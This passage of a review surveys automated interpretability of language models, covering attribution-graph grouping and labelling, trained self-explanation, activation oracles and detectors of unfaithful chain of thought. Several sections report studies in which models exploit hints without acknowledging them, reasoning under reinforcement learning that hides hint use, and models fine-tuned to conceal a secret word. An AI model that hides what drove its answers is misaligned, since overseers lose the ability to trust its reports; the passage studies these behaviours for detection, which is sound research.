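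Most of this time goes into grouping features into supernodes and naming them. A short factual prompt to Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models that researchers trace, gives a graph with 600 to 5,000 features. Several systems now use a language model for the grouping or the naming. They differ mainly in the evidence they give the language model.

### How ADAG groups and describes neurons

ADAG works on a set of related prompts, such as questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. For each prompt, it traces back from the sum of the five highest logits and keeps the neurons whose attribution scores are at least 0.5% of that sum.

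People usually interpret a neuron from the texts that activate it most and the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues object that this misses influence over longer distances. They sampled 128 neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore gives each neuron two profiles for each prompt:

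$$\text{input}_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial e_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $z_j$ is the logit of a likely answer $j$. The input profile estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile estimates how much the neuron contributed to each answer. The slopes come from RelP, the method from the previous section that holds the attention weights constant.

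To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity $a$ of their input profiles and $c$ of their output profiles, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. If $a$ is 0.9 and $c$ is −0.8, their similarity $s$ is 0, whereas the ordinary average of 0.9 and 0 would be 0.45. ADAG averages $s$ over the prompts in which both neurons appear. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as connections and divides the neurons into groups where those connections are weak.

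With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the answers, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method applied to the same profiles. But the groups aren't sharply separated. ADAG's silhouette score was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a score near 0 means that items fit a neighbouring group about as well as their own.

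ADAG then describes the group using a pair of language models, an approach OpenAI researchers introduced for single neurons in 2023. An explainer receives the prompts, with the tokens that most influence the group marked, and writes a description. A simulator receives the description and the unmarked prompts and predicts a score for every token. A second pair does the same for the group's effect on each possible answer. ADAG scores each description by the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

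For example, suppose a group's actual scores for "Dallas", "capital", "state" and "is" are 10, 2, 2 and 0. Given the description "the name Dallas", the simulator might predict 10, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.98. Given "places and words about government", it might predict 10, 10, 10 and 0, which gives 0.53. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predictions of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would also give 0.98.

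ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the best one for inputs and the best one for outputs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, condenses the two into a label of one to three words.

### Comparison with human descriptions

Arora and colleagues compared the explainers with an expert on eight groups of neurons for the Dallas question, which people had put together by hand. The expert saw the same examples as the explainers, and the same simulators scored both:

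| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, model | Outputs, human | Outputs, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight groups | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The models did about as well as the expert on inputs and clearly better on outputs. But each model score is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same measure the table reports. The expert also had to write for a simulator, which may score a list of exact tokens higher than a phrase another person would find clear.

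This test covers only the descriptions, since people had already formed the groups. To test the whole pipeline, Arora and colleagues used ADAG to sort the neurons into 64 groups and then silenced each group by setting its activations to zero. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Silencing the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Silencing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit the labels, although silencing most of the other groups hardly changed the output.

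### Grouping features from their descriptions

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler design with no profiles or clustering algorithm. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, then merges, renames or drops groups in a final pass. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

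The system found a group for the intermediate step (such as Texas) in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, half involving US states and half countries. A manual check of the other three showed that the system had missed the relevant features in two and that the pruned graph for the third contained none. Suppressing the intermediate groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

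The count of 97 is less impressive because GPT-5 mini is also given the question and the target model's three most likely answers. It can use the fact that Dallas is in Texas to work out which group to look for. However, it is instructed to name groups only from the feature descriptions, and the steering results show that the groups affect the answer. A harder test would use questions that the target model answers through unexpected intermediate steps.

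Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded for 66.6% of human groups, 80.8% of automatic groups made from the top 50 features, and 93.4% of automatic groups made from the whole graph. Part of this advantage may arise because the nine wrong options were ungrouped features. People had grouped only about 34 features per graph, so some of the features they left out may have fitted the description equally well. When the model had to match a group to the texts that activate its features, the scores were close, at 81.8% for human groups and 83.2% for automatic ones.

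The low cost makes it possible to search through more graphs than would be practical by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. They read the ten it ranked highest and found two worth reporting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Groups about rivers were active although the text didn't mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that it was already representing the river before naming it. Nobody checked how many of the other 990 graphs were interesting.

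### Testing each feature on new prompts

A feature that is active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt could be responding to that word or helping to produce the next one. Birardi and Paulo use probe prompts to resolve such cases. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new sentences about them. Their program then records where each feature is most active in these sentences.

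Fixed rules use this record to assign each feature one of four roles. A feature may respond to one word, to a family of related words, or diffusely to a relationship, or it may promote a word that is about to appear. For example, one feature was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the probes it was active on "is", "the" and "as", typically just before "capital", so it received the name "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Every assignment follows from a numerical threshold, so a researcher can see why a feature is in its group.

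The first version, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* (2025), ended with a labelled graph for a person to inspect. The 2026 paper adds 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B. Each suppresses the features labelled with one answer and amplifies those labelled with another. For example, to change "Sacramento" to "Austin", the program suppresses the California feature groups and amplifies the Texas ones. A swap counts as a success if the model's continuation contains the first token of the new answer.

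| Type of question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups, and the influential sets had about the same total influence on the output. The labels therefore add information beyond how many features the program changes and how strongly those features affect the output. The success rates are best cases, because for each pair the program tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a better strength if the usual one failed, and counted a success if any setting worked. The program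 also searched over strengths for the random and influential sets.

Human groups exist only for the Dallas graph, so Birardi and Paulo compared them with automatic groups on swaps from the other 49 states to Texas. The automatic groups succeeded in 40 cases and the human groups in 38. Both conditions used automatic groups for the original state, so the comparison tests only the Texas groups.

### Answering questions about a graph

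All these systems return a labelled graph, which a user still has to read. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language-model agents to answer questions about the target model, such as whether a prediction relies on spurious features. The agents use software tools to follow the graph's connections over several steps. To ask a new kind of question, the user writes a new prompt and supplies any extra tools, without training a model.

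One test was to find spurious features in probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. For example, a probe meant to identify someone's profession might rely on their gender. Another test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the agents had to find the word. On both tasks, Tan and colleagues found their system comparable to or better than specialised methods that don't use the graph.

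Tests with a known answer are valuable here because they catch fluent but wrong explanations, but they don't show that the agents needed the graph. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tests another tool-using agent, HARP, on 20 Gemma 2 9B models with secret words. HARP takes an activation from the model, searches a database for texts with similar activations, and identifies their common theme. It did almost as well as a system trained to answer questions about activations and much better than a method based on sparse autoencoder features. A single secret word may be easy to find once an agent can read activations at all. Asking how the model gets from one concept to another would be a better test of the graph.

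Non-experts need more help with the graphs than a label on each group. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application, ELIA, that uses a model that can read images to explain attribution graphs and plots from two other analyses in ordinary prose. In a study with 18 computer science undergraduates, novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%.

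Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced barriers to understanding, since correctness did not correlate significantly with experience (0.30, $p$ = 0.23). With 18 people and scores this close to the maximum, the study could easily have missed a real correlation. It also had no comparison group without the written explanations. The interviews are more informative, because users often found the main circuit graph overwhelming, preferred views they could explore piece by piece, and frequently relied on the person running the session for context.

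### Is a description correct if it predicts activity?

Simulator scoring treats a description as correct if someone who knows only the description can predict what the feature does. This is a good minimum standard because vague or irrelevant descriptions usually fail it, however convincing they sound. ADAG's version is stricter than most because it requires predictions about both inputs and outputs. In the capitals task, several groups had almost the same input description, namely that they respond to the word "Answer" at the end of the prompt. Some of these groups promoted the names of states and others suppressed them, so input descriptions alone would not have distinguished groups with opposite effects.

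Still, different descriptions can predict the same data. If "Dallas" is the only Texan city in the prompts, "the name Dallas" and "cities in Texas" predict the same scores, and only new prompts can distinguish them. When Arora and colleagues repeated the capitals task on Qwen3 32B, one group got the label "Sacramento S-capitals". Silencing it on the Dallas question lowered "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. They discuss it as a group for capitals in general, which fits this result much better than the label does.

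A description can also predict a feature's activity even if the feature has no useful role. Birardi and Paulo cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that automatic interpretation scores can be similar for trained transformers and ones with random weights. Units in a random network may respond consistently to certain words, and a description can capture that pattern without explaining anything the network has learned. ADAG avoids the most obvious form of this problem by describing only neurons with high attribution scores. But those scores, like the output profiles, are estimates from slopes, so even a simulator that predicts them perfectly may not predict what happens when someone changes the neurons.

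ELIA's automatic check has a similar gap. It extracts the factual claims from each explanation and compares them with the data behind the plot, and verified 297 of 308 claims about circuits. This catches a wrong number or a feature placed in the wrong layer, but not a wrong feature name, because the names are part of the data. The model that wrote the explanation also judges whether its broader claims are plausible. In one case, it accepted a claim about what the early layers do, partly because this was "a well-established general principle". The check could therefore accept a standard explanation even when the model being explained behaves unusually.

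### What people still choose, and how errors combine

For ADAG, Arora and colleagues chose 64 groups for the capitals, 20 for a set of medical prompts and 256 for addition. Using too few groups combines neurons with different roles, while using too many splits one role across several labels.

The result also depends on the choice of prompts and the target. ADAG forms its groups from the whole set of prompts, so the graph for the Dallas question contains weak groups labelled "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids". ADAG explains the sum of the top five logits, but an analyst who wants to know why the model preferred "Austin" to "Texas" should trace the difference between those two logits.

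In the other systems, people make similar choices when they write the rules. Birardi and Paulo adjusted their thresholds by hand on trial graphs and didn't measure how much the thresholds affect the results. Their list of English function words also transferred poorly to French. Patel and colleagues instruct GPT-5 mini to drop groups that have no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted answer. This makes a graph easier to read but could be dangerous in an audit. If a model bases a medical answer on the formatting of the question, the formatting features are the most important in the graph, and these instructions would probably remove them.

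Errors can also accumulate across steps. If tracing, pruning, grouping, describing and labelling were each correct 90% of the time, independently, all five would be correct only 59% of the time. The real figure could be higher or lower. A group of 20 features about Texas can still be labelled correctly if one description is wrong, but a mistake in the graph affects every later step. In Patel and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini matched a feature's evidence to the correct one of ten descriptions in 79.9% of cases, so either the description or the matching failed about one time in five.

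The labels that users see may also be less reliable than the descriptions behind them. ADAG uses simulators to score the full descriptions but does not score the short labels. In the capitals results, the same group appears as "Los Angeles California" in one table and "state tokens" in another. Users would form very different ideas of what the group does depending on which label they saw.

When the final result is wrong, it is often hard to tell which step caused the error. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the low success rate for paintings comes from their grouping, the attribution graphs or the transcoder. Arora and colleagues isolated the description step by running human-made groups through the later steps, but few graphs have the human annotations this requires.

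### Checking labels by intervention

Changing a group's activations provides evidence independent of the explainer and simulator. Arora and colleagues used this on a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice, in which a hurried user complains about earlier advice and can't remember which pill to take next. After ADAG analysed 150 variants of the prompt, they silenced or doubled each of ADAG's 20 groups on the original prompt. They generated 50 responses per setting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each was harmful. It judged 28% harmful when no group was changed.

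| Label | Harmful when silenced | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| Safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |

The main finding is that one of the top two groups responds to the word "pills" and makes the model more cautious, while the other responds to "ridiculous" and makes it less cautious. Their attribution scores across the variants support this, correlating with the rate of harmful advice at −0.70 and +0.71, respectively.

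The other three labels don't fit the results. Silencing a group that deflects unsafe requests should produce more harmful answers, but here it eliminated them. Doubling a "safety refusal trigger" should make harmful answers rarer, but their rate more than doubled. With 50 responses per setting, the standard error is about six percentage points, so neither result is likely to be due to chance. Across the variants, the attribution of "medication safety deflection" correlated with harmful advice at −0.57. This seems to support the label, and an auditor who had only the description and this correlation would have had good reason to believe it.

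Large interventions can also damage the model. When "pills safety redirect" was silenced, 21% of responses were incoherent, compared with 5% normally. A useful check therefore tests whether an intervention produces a specific predicted output, not just whether the old output disappears. Birardi and Paulo found that in three of their four sets of questions, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but almost never produced the intended new answer.

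A group's label can be right even if intervening on that group doesn't change the model's top answer. On 18 + 24, neither silencing nor doubling any single group changed Llama's top answer of 42. Silencing the group labelled "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 almost unchanged at 93.8%. But silencing "correct even operand sums" brought the odd numbers 41 and 43 into the most likely answers, with probabilities of 2.8% and 1.5%, as we would expect if that label is right. Many groups probably contribute to the same sum, so a proper test would silence several groups with related labels together and compare the result with silencing random sets of the same size.

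## Training models to report what influenced them

A user can ask the model what its answer was based on instead of ablating text or tracing a graph. This takes one extra prompt, and anyone can read the result. But the explanation is only useful if it agrees with what happens when someone changes the input.

### How often models mention a hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. The researchers added six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, acknowledged the hint 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's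 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and repeats the test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. A text hint changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint by presenting it as a basis for the answer. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By type of hint, the rates were 79.4% for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

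The higher rates don't show that models have become more open about hints, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have been updated. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. A second classifier, which first searched for telltale phrases, classified 97.3% of the reasoning as acknowledging the professor's opinion, while Claude classified only 53.9% that way. Much of the reasoning apparently mentions the professor without making clear that this opinion settled the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports an earlier test in which R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

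Users who see only the final reply learn even less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but 28.6% of the replies did. For gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the reasoning and none of the replies did. The prompt asked the model to select one answer, so there was little reason for the reply to discuss the hint, although Young describes the gap as suppression.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider option B and find an argument for it, and that argument might produce the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete rather than false. This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning unfaithful, but the reasoning still wouldn't show which input made the model switch its answer.

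Models can also explain an answer by editing the input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to make the smallest edit that would change their prediction. Larger models were much more likely to succeed. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and whether it mentions hints, so a model that can find such an edit may still not mention a hint that determined its answer.

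### Using ablations as the answer key

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models to give better reports. They run an ablation or patch on a target model, write the result as a sentence, and fine-tune an explainer model to predict that sentence. The explainer can start as a copy of the target or as a different model.

In the hint-removal task, the target model, Qwen3-8B, answers an MMLU question followed by a line such as "Hint: The answer is B". The program records the target's most likely answer with and without the hint. The explainer receives the question and the hint and predicts how the target's answer would change if the hint were removed. The training set has 12,642 examples and the test set has 1,395.

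Suppose Qwen answers B with the hint and C without it. Only the explanation that the answer would change to C counts as an exact match. An explainer that predicts a change to D is right that the answer changes but gets the content wrong. If it predicts "unchanged from C", the content is right, but it has missed the change.

Li and colleagues score these two parts separately as well. Content match is the share of predictions with the right letter. The has-changed score is the average of two F1 scores, one for "changed" and one for "unchanged", where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Averaging them penalises an explainer that always gives the more common answer. The hint makes a difference in 929 of the test examples, so always predicting "changed" would be right 67% of the time but get a has-changed score of only 40%.

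The other task uses activation patching. The target completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from a list of options, while the program replaces one of the target's activations with one from a sentence about Rome. The explainer gets the original sentence, the patch's location and the inserted activation, and predicts the target's new answer.

| Target | Explainer | Hint removal, exact match | Hint removal, has-changed F1 | Patching, exact match |
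|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 63.8% | 74.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.7% | 71.3% | 41.7% |

Training helps a great deal, though the untrained model's exact-match score of 8.9% probably understates its ability. Li and colleagues report that untrained Qwen predicts a change only 8.6% of the time, and that when the answer stays the same, it names the right letter 96.4% of the time. The answer stays the same in a third of the test examples, so these alone should produce an exact-match score above 20%. The low score may reflect a strict comparison of wording.

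### A frozen target and one kind of hint

An explainer trained this way has learned one narrow skill. It is told which text to consider, which is always a hint, and the answer is a single letter. It doesn't have to find the influential sentence in a long document or explain a whole response. Its reports are not guaranteed to stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs, and text that hijacks the target could also mislead the explainer, since both read the same prompt. Li and colleagues write that users must check such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

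The target also stays frozen while the explainer changes. Even if both start as the same model, the trained explainer describes the model as it was before training, and its own answers may have changed since. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes the same problem in its training, where a prompt that originally changed the model's decision may no longer do so.

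Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, address this by training the model to explain while also keeping its behaviour close to the original. They minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{new}}(\text{explanation}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}\big)$$

where the explanations describe the old model, and the second term penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary prompts. Some answers changed anyway. Where this made the old and new explanations differ, the model's report matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals, although it had never seen an explanation of that behaviour. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), reports matched the old model better than the new one.

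So developers may not need to keep regenerating the labels, as long as the labels still mostly match the model's behaviour. When Guo and colleagues controlled this agreement directly, reports followed the model's current behaviour at 70% agreement or more, and accuracy collapsed at 60% or less. But each model was trained and tested on only one kind of cue.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses much more varied examples. Its CHIVE system samples a model's responses to real user prompts. An investigator model picks out unexpected behaviours, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a JavaScript function whose parameters were called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

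Each experiment provides a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. Two Qwen models trained on these questions improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source, and on hint tests, which were not part of their training. This is better evidence of generalisation than success on more hints of the same kind. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite another training method that gained 35 points on hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

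However, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the trained models while seeing only the transcript. Training the models to write open-ended explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This is a serious limitation because a user who doesn't already suspect a particular sentence needs an open-ended explanation.

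### The case for privileged access

Li and colleagues argue that models have privileged access to their own internals, which makes them better at explaining themselves than other models are. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Two explainers learn from the same correct answers about the same target.
- If success depended only on those answers and on general ability, an equally capable or stronger outside model should do as well as a copy of the target.
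- The copy does better in both directions between Qwen and Llama, so it starts with some relevant advantage.
- The advantage is access to its own internal computation.

The experiments support the first three steps fairly well. The last step is much less secure, because a copy has other advantages.

One advantage a model has in explaining itself is that its activations have the same format as the target's, while an outside model must first learn to translate them. Li and colleagues tested this by having models describe in words what an activation from Llama 3.1 8B represents. They scored each description by how well it predicted the activations on real text. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 out of 100, but the older Llama 3 8B, whose activations are very similar, scored 49.3. Qwen scored 21.1. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 12.6, which rose to 33.8 after they pretrained a layer to translate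 between the two sets of activations.

Li and colleagues see this similarity as part of what privileged access is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues instead that the advantage follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The result for Llama 3 8B favours this second view, since a different model did just as well. On either view, the practical choice of explainer is the target model or a closely related one.

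Activation format can't explain the hint-removal results, where the explainer receives only text. But a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, whereas Llama would often get a different answer. On similar hint questions, Guo and colleagues found that the correct explanations for Qwen and Llama agreed only 53% of the time. A Llama explainer that described its own behaviour would therefore score about 53% on Qwen, not far below the 58.1% it achieved after training. The copy may do better because it shares Qwen's knowledge and tendencies, without inspecting any computation.

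The patching results support the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues withheld the inserted activation, Qwen's exact-match score on itself fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%. This was still higher than the 54.1% Llama scored with the activation. Most of Qwen's score on this task therefore comes from the text and the location of the patch.

Guo and colleagues offer better evidence that reports and answers share some computation. They patched activations at many locations and measured how far each patch shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and at 0.53 in the model trained without it. Both prompts begin with the same question, which makes some correlation unavoidable but doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

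Other tests give conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' own explanations helped predict their behaviour better than explanations from other model families, even stronger ones. This held for the Gemma 3 models, which produce no hidden reasoning that could give them an advantage. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on CHIVE questions about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which models guessed their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, no better than they guessed that of other models.

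A copy's advantage thus seems to depend on the task. It is large when the explainer has to name a specific answer that the target would give, but it disappeared on a varied set of yes-or-no questions that could apparently be answered from the transcript. None of these results shows that a model can generally look up the cause of its own output.

### Explainers that read activations

An activation oracle takes activations as its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by fine-tuning a copy of the target. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the program adds a target activation $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length as $h$:

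$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The training data consist of about a million examples. Some are questions about the target's instructions, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest are requests for the words just before or after the activations. For Qwen3-8B, training takes ten hours on one H100 chip.

These answers come from the text around the activations, whereas Li and colleagues take theirs from interventions. The oracle therefore learns to report what an activation represents, which may not be what caused the output. It can also succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing the original passage and answering from that. In that case, it provides no information beyond what a reader could get from the prompt.

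To test whether the oracle can do more than recover the input text, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. The oracles gave the right fact about 14% of the time for the open models, compared with 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. On models trained to hint at a secret word, the oracle found the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Oracles can therefore extract information that isn't in the text, but their answers are often wrong and they don't indicate which answers are uncertain.

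In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced invented details and vague answers, mainly by writing better training questions. The questions are about what the target will write next and are meant to be hard to answer from the preceding text alone. The researchers also found that they could filter out guesses by asking ten times and accepting an answer only when at least eight responses agreed. This raised accuracy on the secret words from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases got an answer. They report that invented details are still frequent and that, in many settings, the target's written reasoning gives the same insight.

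CHIVE is again the most relevant test for finding causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the target model's behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text. None of these tools improved its predictions for either target model, nor did they help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited text and the behaviour, but those from the natural-language autoencoder explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

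The test excluded patching and steering because using them would come close to running the experiment itself. Its results therefore count against reading activations as a way to find causes, but not against methods that intervene. The test also covers only behaviours that a simple edit to the prompt can explain.

### Checking written reasoning against circuits

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, so another option is to compare the reasoning with a trace of the model's computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CIE-Scorer. The system selects a few tokens in each sentence of the reasoning, favouring ones where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It builds a small attribution graph for each sentence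 from these tokens alone, which cuts peak memory use by about half compared with an earlier circuit-based detector.

A neural network turns each graph into a vector. CIE-Scorer computes a second vector for each sentence by averaging the model's activations over the sentence's tokens. It then links the sentences into two networks, one for each set of vectors, and measures the distance between the networks. Training on human-labelled examples makes this distance small for faithful reasoning and large for unfaithful reasoning.

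CIE-Scorer was 69% to 78% accurate on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B across four sets of questions, which covered logic, common misconceptions, mathematics and biology. A language model that judged only the text scored between 53% and 74%. A detector trained on one subject often worked on another, but detectors transferred poorly to and from mathematics. Because about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, CIE-Scorer couldn't settle whether a particular explanation is faithful, but it could help choose which responses to examine more closely.

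The labels also limit what this accuracy shows. Human annotators marked reasoning as unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer already chosen, or if its steps didn't really connect the question to the answer. They couldn't see the model's computation, so the detector learned to reproduce judgements based on the written reasoning alone. The test doesn't show whether the detector would catch reasoning that looks sound but leaves out the real cause. Hint experiments could test this, because the experimenter can tell whether the hint changed the answer by comparing runs with and without it.

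## Whether explanations give control

An accurate explanation doesn't necessarily help anyone control a model, and "control" can mean three things here. Users may be able to choose what the explanation covers. They may be able to change the output by changing the cause identified in the explanation. Someone may also be able to change the explanation without changing the model's behavior.

### Choosing what to explain

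One response can have several correct explanations. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict it. If only the prompt can receive credit and the French words stay fixed, most of it goes to "black". A user who asks about the whole French sentence gets a third set of scores.

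Confusing these questions can lead to the wrong fix. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the highest scores go to words the model wrote just before it. The scores only show which words helped to predict the next token, but a user might conclude that the source document played no part, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. On 120 short factual questions, the model's own words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Excluding the model's words also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and the new ranking had a 0.63 correlation with the old one.

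Switching between the logit, log-probability and probability of the same token changed the ranking even more, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.62. Some of this may be numerical error, because Nguyen used integrated gradients on a model that sends each token to a few expert networks, and the scores typically missed the total they should add up to by about half or more.

Users can also name the token they expected and ask why the model produced a different one. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) introduced this approach for language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to benchmark failures by tracing the difference between the logits of the wrong and right tokens.

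In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where " and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it did so only in the larger Qwen3-4B.

Masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough, on average, to move the model away from the wrong token. This gives useful control, though moving away from an error doesn't guarantee the right answer. The method also requires a single wrong token and a replacement that puts the response back on track. Tan, Zhang and colleagues found both for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark.

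Tracing also requires choosing a level of detail. After "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$", a model wrote "0" instead of "1" as the next digit. Neither the token scores nor a graph of whole activation vectors explained why, and the researchers suspect that only a trace of individual neurons would.

### Reading a signal and editing it

An explanation gives control over a model only if changing what it names produces the output it predicts. Some of ADAG's labels failed this test on medical advice. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable signal may have no causal connection to the output. Researchers often assume, without testing it, that editing an activation that carries some information will control the related behaviour.

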